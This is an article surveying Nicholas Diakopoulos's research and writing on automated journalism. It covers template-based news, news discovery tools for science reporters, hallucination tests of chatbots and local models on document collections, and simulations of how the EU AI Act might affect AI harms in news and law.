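The Tow Center's *How Automated Journalism Works* describes how software turns data into an article. For example, if a company earned $1.10 a share when analysts expected $1.00, the software would first collect the data, including last year's profit and the analysts' forecast. It would then identify notable facts, such as the company beating the forecast by 10%, rank them by importance, and arrange them according to preset rules. Finally, it would fill in a template such as "[company] earned [profit] a share, [beating or missing] expectations", and the finished article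 would go to the publisher's system.

People make most of the editorial decisions before any figures arrive. They write the templates, choose the data and decide how big a difference counts as news. In an interview for Digiday's *Robot attack*, Diakopoulos called the software they use an "alien word processor", because writers have to insert data and logic into their text.

People also have to catch the mistakes. For example, a company might earn $2.00 a share one year, split each share in two, and earn $1.10 a share the next. Adjusted for the split, profit per share has risen 10% from $1.00, but a template that ignores the split will report a fall of 45%. An editor who notices can hold the article, or correct it if it has already appeared. Somebody then has to change the rule, or the template will repeat the mistake for every company that splits its shares.

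Diakopoulos expected people to check the data going into automated news systems or the text coming out, and to have the power to stop the process. But checking every article would take much of the time automation saves. A publisher with thousands of earnings reports will probably check a sample and any extreme figures, and some errors will reach readers. Publishers still used automation, and by 2018 roughly a quarter of Bloomberg News content involved some of it.

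### Bots and news feeds

The book's later chapters cover how news reaches people. News bots send out stories, answer questions and collect responses. Diakopoulos had launched one himself, the bot that posted personal stories from *New York Times* comments.

Distribution algorithms choose what each reader sees. In headline testing, a simple case, software tries several headlines on readers, treats each click as a reward, and learns to show the headline that attracts the most clicks. A newsroom that cares about more than clicks needs a different reward, and Diakopoulos wanted news organizations to design feeds around public service. He told Digiday that *The New York Times* had increased its click-through rate by 55% when it adapted editors' picks to a reader's location. The increase is good evidence that personalization attracts clicks, but it doesn't measure whether readers were better informed.

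### Reception

Reviewers liked the book. One academic reviewer thought few people were better equipped to write it and praised its restraint about AI, a term Diakopoulos tended to avoid, instead describing the parts of each system. The reviewer's main reservation was that Diakopoulos developed an idea of hybrid journalism without engaging with Andrew Chadwick's 2013 book *The Hybrid Media System*. The reviewer had a professional connection to Diakopoulos, having co-edited *News Automation* (Lindén, Tuulonen and colleagues, 2019), an industry guide that Diakopoulos helped write.

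The publisher also quotes praise from *Times Higher Education* and the *Business Post*, whose reviewer called Diakopoulos's can-do attitude "a refreshing antidote" to anxiety about the media. Publishers pick the most favorable lines, so these quotes are weak evidence of what critics thought overall. In its own summary, the publisher is more guarded about automation, saying that it lets journalists produce more stories and sometimes better ones, "but rarely both".

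### Tools for finding science stories

At Northwestern, Diakopoulos's lab has concentrated on the start of the reporting process, when a journalist notices a possible story. The lab uses algorithms to point journalists to potentially newsworthy information, an approach it calls computational news discovery. His CAREER grant supported this work. One tool, Lead Locator, uses a national voter file to rank US counties by features such as extreme turnout and shifts in voting, then suggests places for politics reporters to cover. Another, Algorithm Tips, searches government documents for algorithms that reporters might investigate.

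Sachita Nishal, a researcher at Northwestern, led the work on tools for science journalists. These reporters can read only a fraction of new research, and many depend on press releases, which come mostly from prestigious institutions and journals. In *Understanding Practices around Computational News Discovery Tools* (2023), Nishal, Sinchai and Diakopoulos built a prototype news discovery tool for preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review. They developed it using about 85,500 computer science papers from 2017 to 2021 on the preprint server arXiv, and gave journalists about 18,500 from 2022 to explore.

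In *From Crowd Ratings to Predictive Models of Newsworthiness to Support Science Journalism*, Nishal and Diakopoulos had already worked out how to score newsworthiness. Online raters judged papers on topicality, controversy, the size of their likely impact and whether that impact was good or bad. The public dataset, *predicting newsworthiness*, has ratings for 500 papers. The researchers trained a model to predict the combined ratings from features of the text, and it could then score any new paper from 0 to 100.

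The crowd's ratings of 55 abstracts correlated only moderately (0.38) with those of two people who had experience in science reporting. These experts considered eight of the model's top ten papers newsworthy, and ten of its top 15.

A separate score estimated how well a paper suited a particular news outlet. The software turned abstracts and past news articles into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. It averaged only the closest 10% of matches for each outlet, since a magazine may want a paper on privacy even if it mostly covers other topics. For each paper, GPT-3, an early large language model, also wrote three possible headlines, which the researchers called news angles.

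Journalists saw a list of papers that they could filter by date and rank by either score. The angles appeared above each abstract, with a link to the full paper so journalists could check them. The researchers avoided outright recommendations so that journalists would use their own judgment.

Eleven science and technology journalists tried the prototype in online interviews of about an hour, looking for leads they might pursue while Nishal asked questions. Most concentrated on highly ranked papers, and they generally commented positively on the newsworthiness score. One could not understand a paper's title until reading an angle that mentioned racial differences in COVID-19 projections. Another trusted the high scores more after looking at some low-ranked papers and finding them very technical.

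Three reporters with more than a decade of experience paid little attention to the newsworthiness score at first, while two newer freelancers, whose recent pitches editors had rejected as too niche, found the outlet score educational.

The journalists wanted more control than the prototype allowed. Almost all asked for a way to search or filter by topic. They wanted to know what had gone into a newsworthiness score, such as how much came from controversy. Freelancers asked for a separate score for each outlet and rankings that reflected their own interests and past work. The journalists also expected to check the angles for accuracy and choose the story themselves.

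One journalist worried that 20 or 30 competitors would see the same leads. Two looked for papers with middling scores, hoping to find something others had missed. Shared leads would be a real problem for a successful tool, because each user would gain less as more rivals adopted it.

The study is better evidence of what journalists want than of whether the tool improves their work. Nobody used it for weeks on real assignments, and the researchers did not compare it with journalists' usual methods. One participant, however, said that getting two stories a year from it would be reason enough to check it weekly.

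Participants had also asked for definitions of technical terms. *De-jargonizing Science for Journalists with GPT-4* (2024) describes a pilot in which a newer model picked out terms a particular reader might not know and explained them in the context of the paper. The researchers compared its choices with terms two of them had marked by hand.

*Using Generative Agents to Create Tip Sheets for Investigative Data Reporting* (Veerbeek and Diakopoulos, 2024) describes a system that gives software a larger share of the work. A user supplies a dataset and a description of it, and AI agents in roles like data analyst, investigative reporter and data editor then produce a sheet of possible leads. The researchers tested the system against real investigative stories and found that its leads were more newsworthy and more often valid than those from a version without agents.

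### The forecast about jobs

When the book came out, Diakopoulos told Georgia Tech that AI would change jobs "but it won't take jobs away". He thought AI was "too brittle and bound to the data" to replace a journalist completely. He also cited McKinsey estimates that existing technology could automate about 15% of reporters' time and 9% of editors' time, compared with 69% for paralegals.

Those estimates were weak support for a forecast because they covered only already demonstrated technology. Even if the 15% were right, a newsroom with 100 reporters could produce the same output with 85, so jobs would be safe only if employers used the saved time for more journalism.

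Diakopoulos also expected automation to create work, such as writing templates, maintaining data and checking quality. In *Guide to Automated Journalism* (2016), Graefe had also predicted new jobs but thought automation would probably replace journalists who covered only routine topics. Graefe's forecast was more careful, because a reporter who loses a job writing earnings stories may not get one designing the software.

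The claim about brittleness is now the most outdated. In *Hybridization*, Diakopoulos wrote that algorithms handled unexpected situations poorly and that machine learning did not suit tasks requiring complex reasoning, broad background knowledge or common sense. That was reasonable in 2019, when automated articles depended on templates. AI models in 2026 can follow long chains of reasoning, draw on wide knowledge and write about an unfamiliar subject without a template. In his own 2024 research, he and Veerbeek gave AI agents analytical and editorial roles that the book had largely left to people.

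His point about sources holds up better. He told Digiday that AI could not listen and respond, negotiate with sources or push back. AI can now hold a conversation and ask follow-up questions, but a source who could lose their job by talking also needs to trust that somebody will protect them.

Newsrooms may also be slow to use AI's capabilities. For *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can*, Cifliku and Heuer (2026) interviewed 21 local journalists in Germany and showed them videos of two prototypes for computational news discovery. The journalists used AI mainly to help with text and rarely to process data, though they were willing to use it to find stories. This fits Diakopoulos's forecast that AI would change journalists' tasks. But 21 interviews cannot measure employment, so they do not test his claim that AI would not take jobs.

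Job figures alone would not settle the question either. The number of local newsrooms in Germany is falling, and Cifliku and Heuer say newsrooms adopt automation partly because their revenue is declining. A publisher that loses advertising may cut reporters first and buy AI tools later. AI would not have caused those cuts, but it could make the publisher less likely to hire again when its finances improve.

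## Generative AI in news and the regulation of AI

Generative AI produces text, images or other content on request. In 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Diakopoulos started Generative AI in the Newsroom, a website about the technology's use in journalism. In a paper for an April 2023 workshop in Hamburg, Nishal and Diakopoulos (2024) asked which steps of news production might benefit from generative AI and how it would affect journalists' agency and creativity.

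The Knight Foundation then gave Northwestern $1 million for the Generative AI + Journalism Initiative (GAIN), led by Diakopoulos and Jeremy Gilbert of Medill, according to MediaPost's *Northwestern To Study GenAI Issues With Knight Foundation Grant*. Northwestern University's *Northwestern launches effort to develop best practices for news organizations* (2024) describes the project as a way to help journalists understand what the technology can and cannot do, at a time when small and mid-sized newsrooms were falling behind. Diakopoulos and Gilbert hoped it would free reporters from routine tasks to work on important stories and investigations, which is close to Diakopoulos's 2019 forecast about jobs. They have since tested how reliable the technology's output is.

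Also in 2024, the Associated Press published *Generative AI in Journalism*, for which Diakopoulos, Cools and colleagues surveyed almost 300 people who work in news. The report covered changes in newsroom work and the ethical problems that came with them. It came out less than a year and a half after ChatGPT, so it is now mainly a record of how newsrooms first reacted.

Reisjå and Løvlie (2026), in *The GenAI Catch-22*, interviewed nine managers and journalists at four large Norwegian news organizations before and after the 2025 parliamentary election. All four organizations already used generative AI for research, data analysis and drafting. The newspaper VG told its journalists to run any new idea past an AI service before discussing it with a colleague, and a record 60% of them were using AI during the election. At Dagbladet, software drafted short news stories from other outlets' reports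 in seconds. A reporter there said this left him more time for his own journalism, as GAIN's founders had hoped.

Three of the four newsrooms had wanted to offer chatbots that answered voters' questions, but the organizations scaled down or shelved most of their plans for readers during early testing. Reisjå and Løvlie also warn that newsrooms rely on experienced journalists to catch AI's mistakes, while heavy use of AI may weaken the skills those journalists need to do so. Ten months of interviews cannot show whether this is happening.

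### Testing chatbots on a reporter's documents

For *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos tested three tools on a task many reporters face, answering questions from a large set of documents. They collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. Their five queries ranged from a broad request for the main arguments for a ban to detailed requests about particular court cases.

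The researchers tested ChatGPT running GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google product that attaches citations to its answers. Gemini processed all the documents at once, while the other two searched for relevant passages and answered from those. The researchers ran every query with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except that ChatGPT accepted no more than 100. One researcher checked the 40 responses sentence by sentence for hallucinations, defined here as statements that the documents did not support.

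Twelve of the 40 responses had at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. Faulty responses averaged 1.5 hallucinations for ChatGPT, four for Gemini and three for NotebookLM. The paper is inconsistent about whether ChatGPT or Gemini had only 10 responses, but its other figures point to ChatGPT. In that case, there were 36 hallucinations in total, and the five that the team rated "alarming" make up 14% of them, as the paper reports.

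In one of those five, ChatGPT described the TikTok ban as American retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea absent from the document it cited. Most of the errors were less obvious. The tools often described a document in ways its text did not support, such as by calling an article "written for a general audience". They also dropped attributions, which can present an opinion as a fact, for example if a senator says at a hearing that TikTok is dangerous and the tool writes only that TikTok is dangerous.

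A reporter who checks only names, dates and figures against the documents will miss this kind of error, because all of those may be correct. Hagar and colleagues want reporters to check who made each claim and whether the document argues a point or only mentions it. This requires reading the passage, and they concede that it may cancel out the time saved. They thought facts and names were likely to be accurate, but several hallucinations contained invented quotations, so reporters also have to check every quotation.

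The researchers concluded that the choice of tool matters more than the wording of the prompt, but the sample is small for that conclusion. If all three tools were equally prone to error, NotebookLM would still produce two or fewer of the 12 faulty responses about 7% of the time. The researchers call their findings directional.

The tests date from July and August 2025. OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models, so these rates do not apply to the models reporters use now. The test is simple enough for a newsroom to repeat on its own documents with a current model.

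### Small models on a laptop

Investigative reporters often can't upload leaked or confidential documents to a company's servers. *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert, 2025) therefore tested three small models that ran on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B.

Their system first had the model summarize the collection and plan several separate lines of inquiry. For each one, the model searched the documents and wrote a report, with a code after each claim that led to the exact source passage. Another step scored the reports for relevance and coverage, and the model merged those that passed into a single brief. A run usually took two to three hours.

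One collection had 64 articles and reports about AI's effect on the environment. The other had 292 legal filings, building designs, permits and letters about Donald Trump's golf course in Aberdeen, Scotland. The researchers gave each hallucination one point if it was minor, two if major and three if critical. They added up the points in each report and averaged the totals.

| Model | Documents | Claims supported by a cited passage | Hallucination score | Invalid citations |
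|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | AI and environment | 95% | 1.83 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | AI and environment | 100% | 8.57 | 10% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | AI and environment | 92% | 22.50 | 0% |
| Qwen 3 14B | Golf course | 98% | 1.00 | 0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Golf course | 100% | 1.50 | 0% |

Gemma needed more memory than the laptop had for the golf course documents, so it has no second row.

GPT-OSS had no invalid citations on the environmental documents, yet it had by far the worst hallucination score. A citation can point to a real passage even when the sentences around it come from elsewhere. Hagar and colleagues suspect that GPT-OSS drew on its training data, because it often mentioned documents and facts its searches had not found. The training data probably covers AI's environmental impact more than a Scottish golf course's planning permits, so the explanation is plausible, but two collections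 are too few to confirm it.

The system had no step for correcting mistakes, so any hallucination in a report that passed went into the final brief. Merging reports could also create new hallucinations. Qwen, the most reliable model, added two severe ones and an invalid citation when it combined its golf course reports. So a reporter who had carefully checked the separate reports would still have to check the brief.

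Running a model locally also makes a newsroom less dependent on AI companies. Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026), in *FAccT-Checked*, a review of research on AI in journalism, argue that editorial decisions are shifting toward the vendors and platforms that supply the technology. Newsroom policies rarely, if ever, give practical guidance on working with outside companies' tools, according to CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism*. Journalism schools have ties to these companies too. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a collaboration with Medill's Knight Lab for the new academic year.

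### Simulating the effects of a law

Diakopoulos has also tried to anticipate AI's effects through scenario writing. People or language models write short stories about a possible future, and researchers use the stories to identify harms and compare ways of preventing them. He worked with Kimon Kieslich and Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam, where he had spent his sabbatical, to collect such stories about generative AI in the news and draw up a list of 50 harms in 10 groups.

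Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, used the list of harms to assess Article 50 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Article 50 deals with transparency, including telling people when AI has generated content. GPT-4 wrote three stories about each harm, all set in the United States in 2029. The researchers then gave the model the text of Article 50, told it that the law was in force and had it rewrite each story.

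In one story, a reader named Mary cannot escape a stream of highly partisan political news. In the rewritten version, labels reading "AI-generated" make her suspicious, and she looks for articles by human writers who disagree.

Two of the researchers checked whether the stories showed the intended harms and dropped 11 harms that GPT-4 could not depict well, including discrimination. That left 117 pairs of stories. The team recruited 234 people in the United States, who each rated three pairs, so six people rated each pair. They scored each story from 1 to 5 on how severe the harm was, how plausible it was, how many people it could affect and how specific it was to vulnerable groups. Half of the participants read the rewritten version first.

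| Group of harms | Harms tested | Average change in severity under Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal rights (copyright only) | 1 | −0.89 |
| Autonomy | 2 | −0.72 |
| Labor | 5 | −0.63 |
| Political | 4 | −0.56 |
| Well-being | 2 | −0.44 |
| Trustworthiness | 5 | −0.36 |
| Media quality | 12 | −0.34 |
| Social cohesion | 4 | Not significant |
| Education | 2 | Not significant |
| Security | 2 | Not significant |

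Across all the stories, the average severity rating fell by 0.38 from 3.66, and the rating for how many people the harm could affect fell by 0.23. Ratings for media fatigue rose slightly. Barnett and colleagues suggest that labels give tired readers one more thing to process.

These numbers measure people's reactions to stories in which GPT-4's text determined how well the law worked. Mary noticed the label and acted on it, but a real reader might see it and do nothing, a problem that critics of transparency had already pointed out. The ratings are therefore little evidence of whether Article 50 would change anyone's behavior. The researchers also had no comparison rewrite, such as one under an unrelated law. GPT-4 may write happier stories when told that any new law is in force, so the study cannot isolate the effect of Article 50.

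The raters also disagreed a great deal. A later paper reports an average agreement of 0.07, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. An average over hundreds of ratings can still be informative, but an average of six people's ratings for a single story is unreliable. Barnett and colleagues recommend the method as a low-cost first step before experiments or pilot programs, and it shouldn't be treated as more than that.

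That later paper takes the method further. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, looked for good combinations of measures against three harms: political manipulation, unemployment and media sensationalism. Members of the public had proposed the measures. There were 31 for political manipulation alone, which allows more than two billion combinations, so the researchers scored each combination they tried with a formula:

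score = α × (reduction in harm) − β × (cost) + γ × (public support)

The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts. Reduction in harm was calculated from rewritten stories, as before, with severity counting for 65% and the number of people affected for 35%. The four researchers estimated the costs themselves. Public support combined how strongly people agreed with a measure and how high a priority they gave it.

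Asking people to rate every rewritten story would have cost too much, so a language model, o3-mini, rated them instead. On 18 test stories, its severity ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with people's. A genetic algorithm searched for high-scoring combinations by starting with random ones, mixing those that scored well and making occasional random changes. It stopped when it no longer found anything better.

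With equal weights, the best combination usually contained a single measure and lowered severity by an average of 1.28 points. When only harm counted, it contained about 11 measures and lowered severity by 1.76 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from the first measure. For political manipulation, this measure required technology companies to be transparent about how they collect and use data. In the runs that ignored cost, two-thirds of the best combinations included something the researchers considered legally or technically unworkable, such as a government ban on using AI to misrepresent facts.

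The reductions are probably overstated, because an algorithm that keeps the highest scores will also keep combinations that happened to get a generous rewrite or rating. The ranking is more useful than the size of the effect. The researchers intend it as a starting point for discussion among policymakers, who have not yet tested it.

### AI in legal disputes

For two 2026 papers on legal disputes, Diakopoulos and his Amsterdam colleagues went back to asking people directly. For *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026) had 100 people write stories about how generative AI might affect a legal dispute five years in the future. Half were legal professionals and half other citizens, with equal numbers from the EU and the United States. If a story looked machine-written, the researchers asked the participant to withdraw it if it was, and they replaced 19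 stories that way.

They sorted the risks and benefits into broad categories and counted each category once per story. The Europeans' stories had 53 mentions of risks and 37 of benefits, while the Americans' had 48 and 52. EU citizens mentioned the fewest benefits and EU legal professionals the most risks. With 25 people in each group, these differences are only suggestive, and they can't show whether the AI Act played a part. Risks and benefits conflicted most sharply in stories about AI judges and mediators, because writers expected large savings in time and money but also feared errors and bias.

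For *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues surveyed 488 Germans who were representative of the population in age, gender and education. Participants read a scenario in which a tenant and a landlord each ask an AI tool for legal advice and fail to agree. The two go to court, where another AI tool mediates without a human judge.

The AI Act treats the advice as limited risk and the mediation as high risk, but the respondents rated them almost the same. Their average agreement that the benefits outweighed the risks was 3.29 out of 5 for the advice and 3.28 for the mediation. Their reasons differed more. They named AI errors most often for both uses, but the lack of a human element came second for mediation and third for advice. A rent dispute is fairly low-stakes, and everyone rated both uses after reading the same story, so a criminal case might have produced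 a wider gap.

People already seem to be using AI this way. In a random sample of 1,600 US federal court complaints, the share that detection software flagged for AI-generated text rose from almost nothing to more than 18% in 2026, according to beSpacific's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*. The paper argues that people without lawyers are putting a larger burden on the courts. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the paper has not shown that AI leads to weaker cases.

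### General-purpose models and the EU AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The level depends largely on what people use the system for. A tool that helps a judge research facts and apply the law is high-risk, so its provider must assess and manage the risks. Lawyers and citizens can use the same technology on the same dispute without it counting as high-risk.

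In 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Helberger and Diakopoulos argued that general-purpose models fit badly into its risk categories. A chatbot can summarize a recipe, draft a tenant's complaint or help a judge with a ruling, so it has no single use by which to judge its risk.

The adopted Act kept the four levels and added separate rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. Under Article 51, a model can count as having "systemic risk" depending on its size and potential impact, and its developer must then manage that risk. This partly answers the 2023 objection, because the most powerful models now carry obligations regardless of how people use them. The Act's treatment of individual uses did not change, and a tenant's legal chatbot still falls outside the high-risk level.

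Kieslich and colleagues doubt that the line between AI tools for judges and those for everyone else is in the right place, since the people in their study also expected errors and bias from tools for lawyers and citizens. There is good reason to treat judges' tools differently because, unlike a chatbot's advice, a judge's decision is binding. But a tenant who gets bad advice from a chatbot may drop a valid claim, so no judge will ever see the mistake.

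They also object that the Act does not require companies to consult the public when they assess risks, and they propose using scenarios from the people affected. Such consultation could make the rules stricter as well as broader. Some Germans in Kieslich and colleagues' survey argued that AI can never replace a human judge and the Act should treat its use in court as an unacceptable risk.
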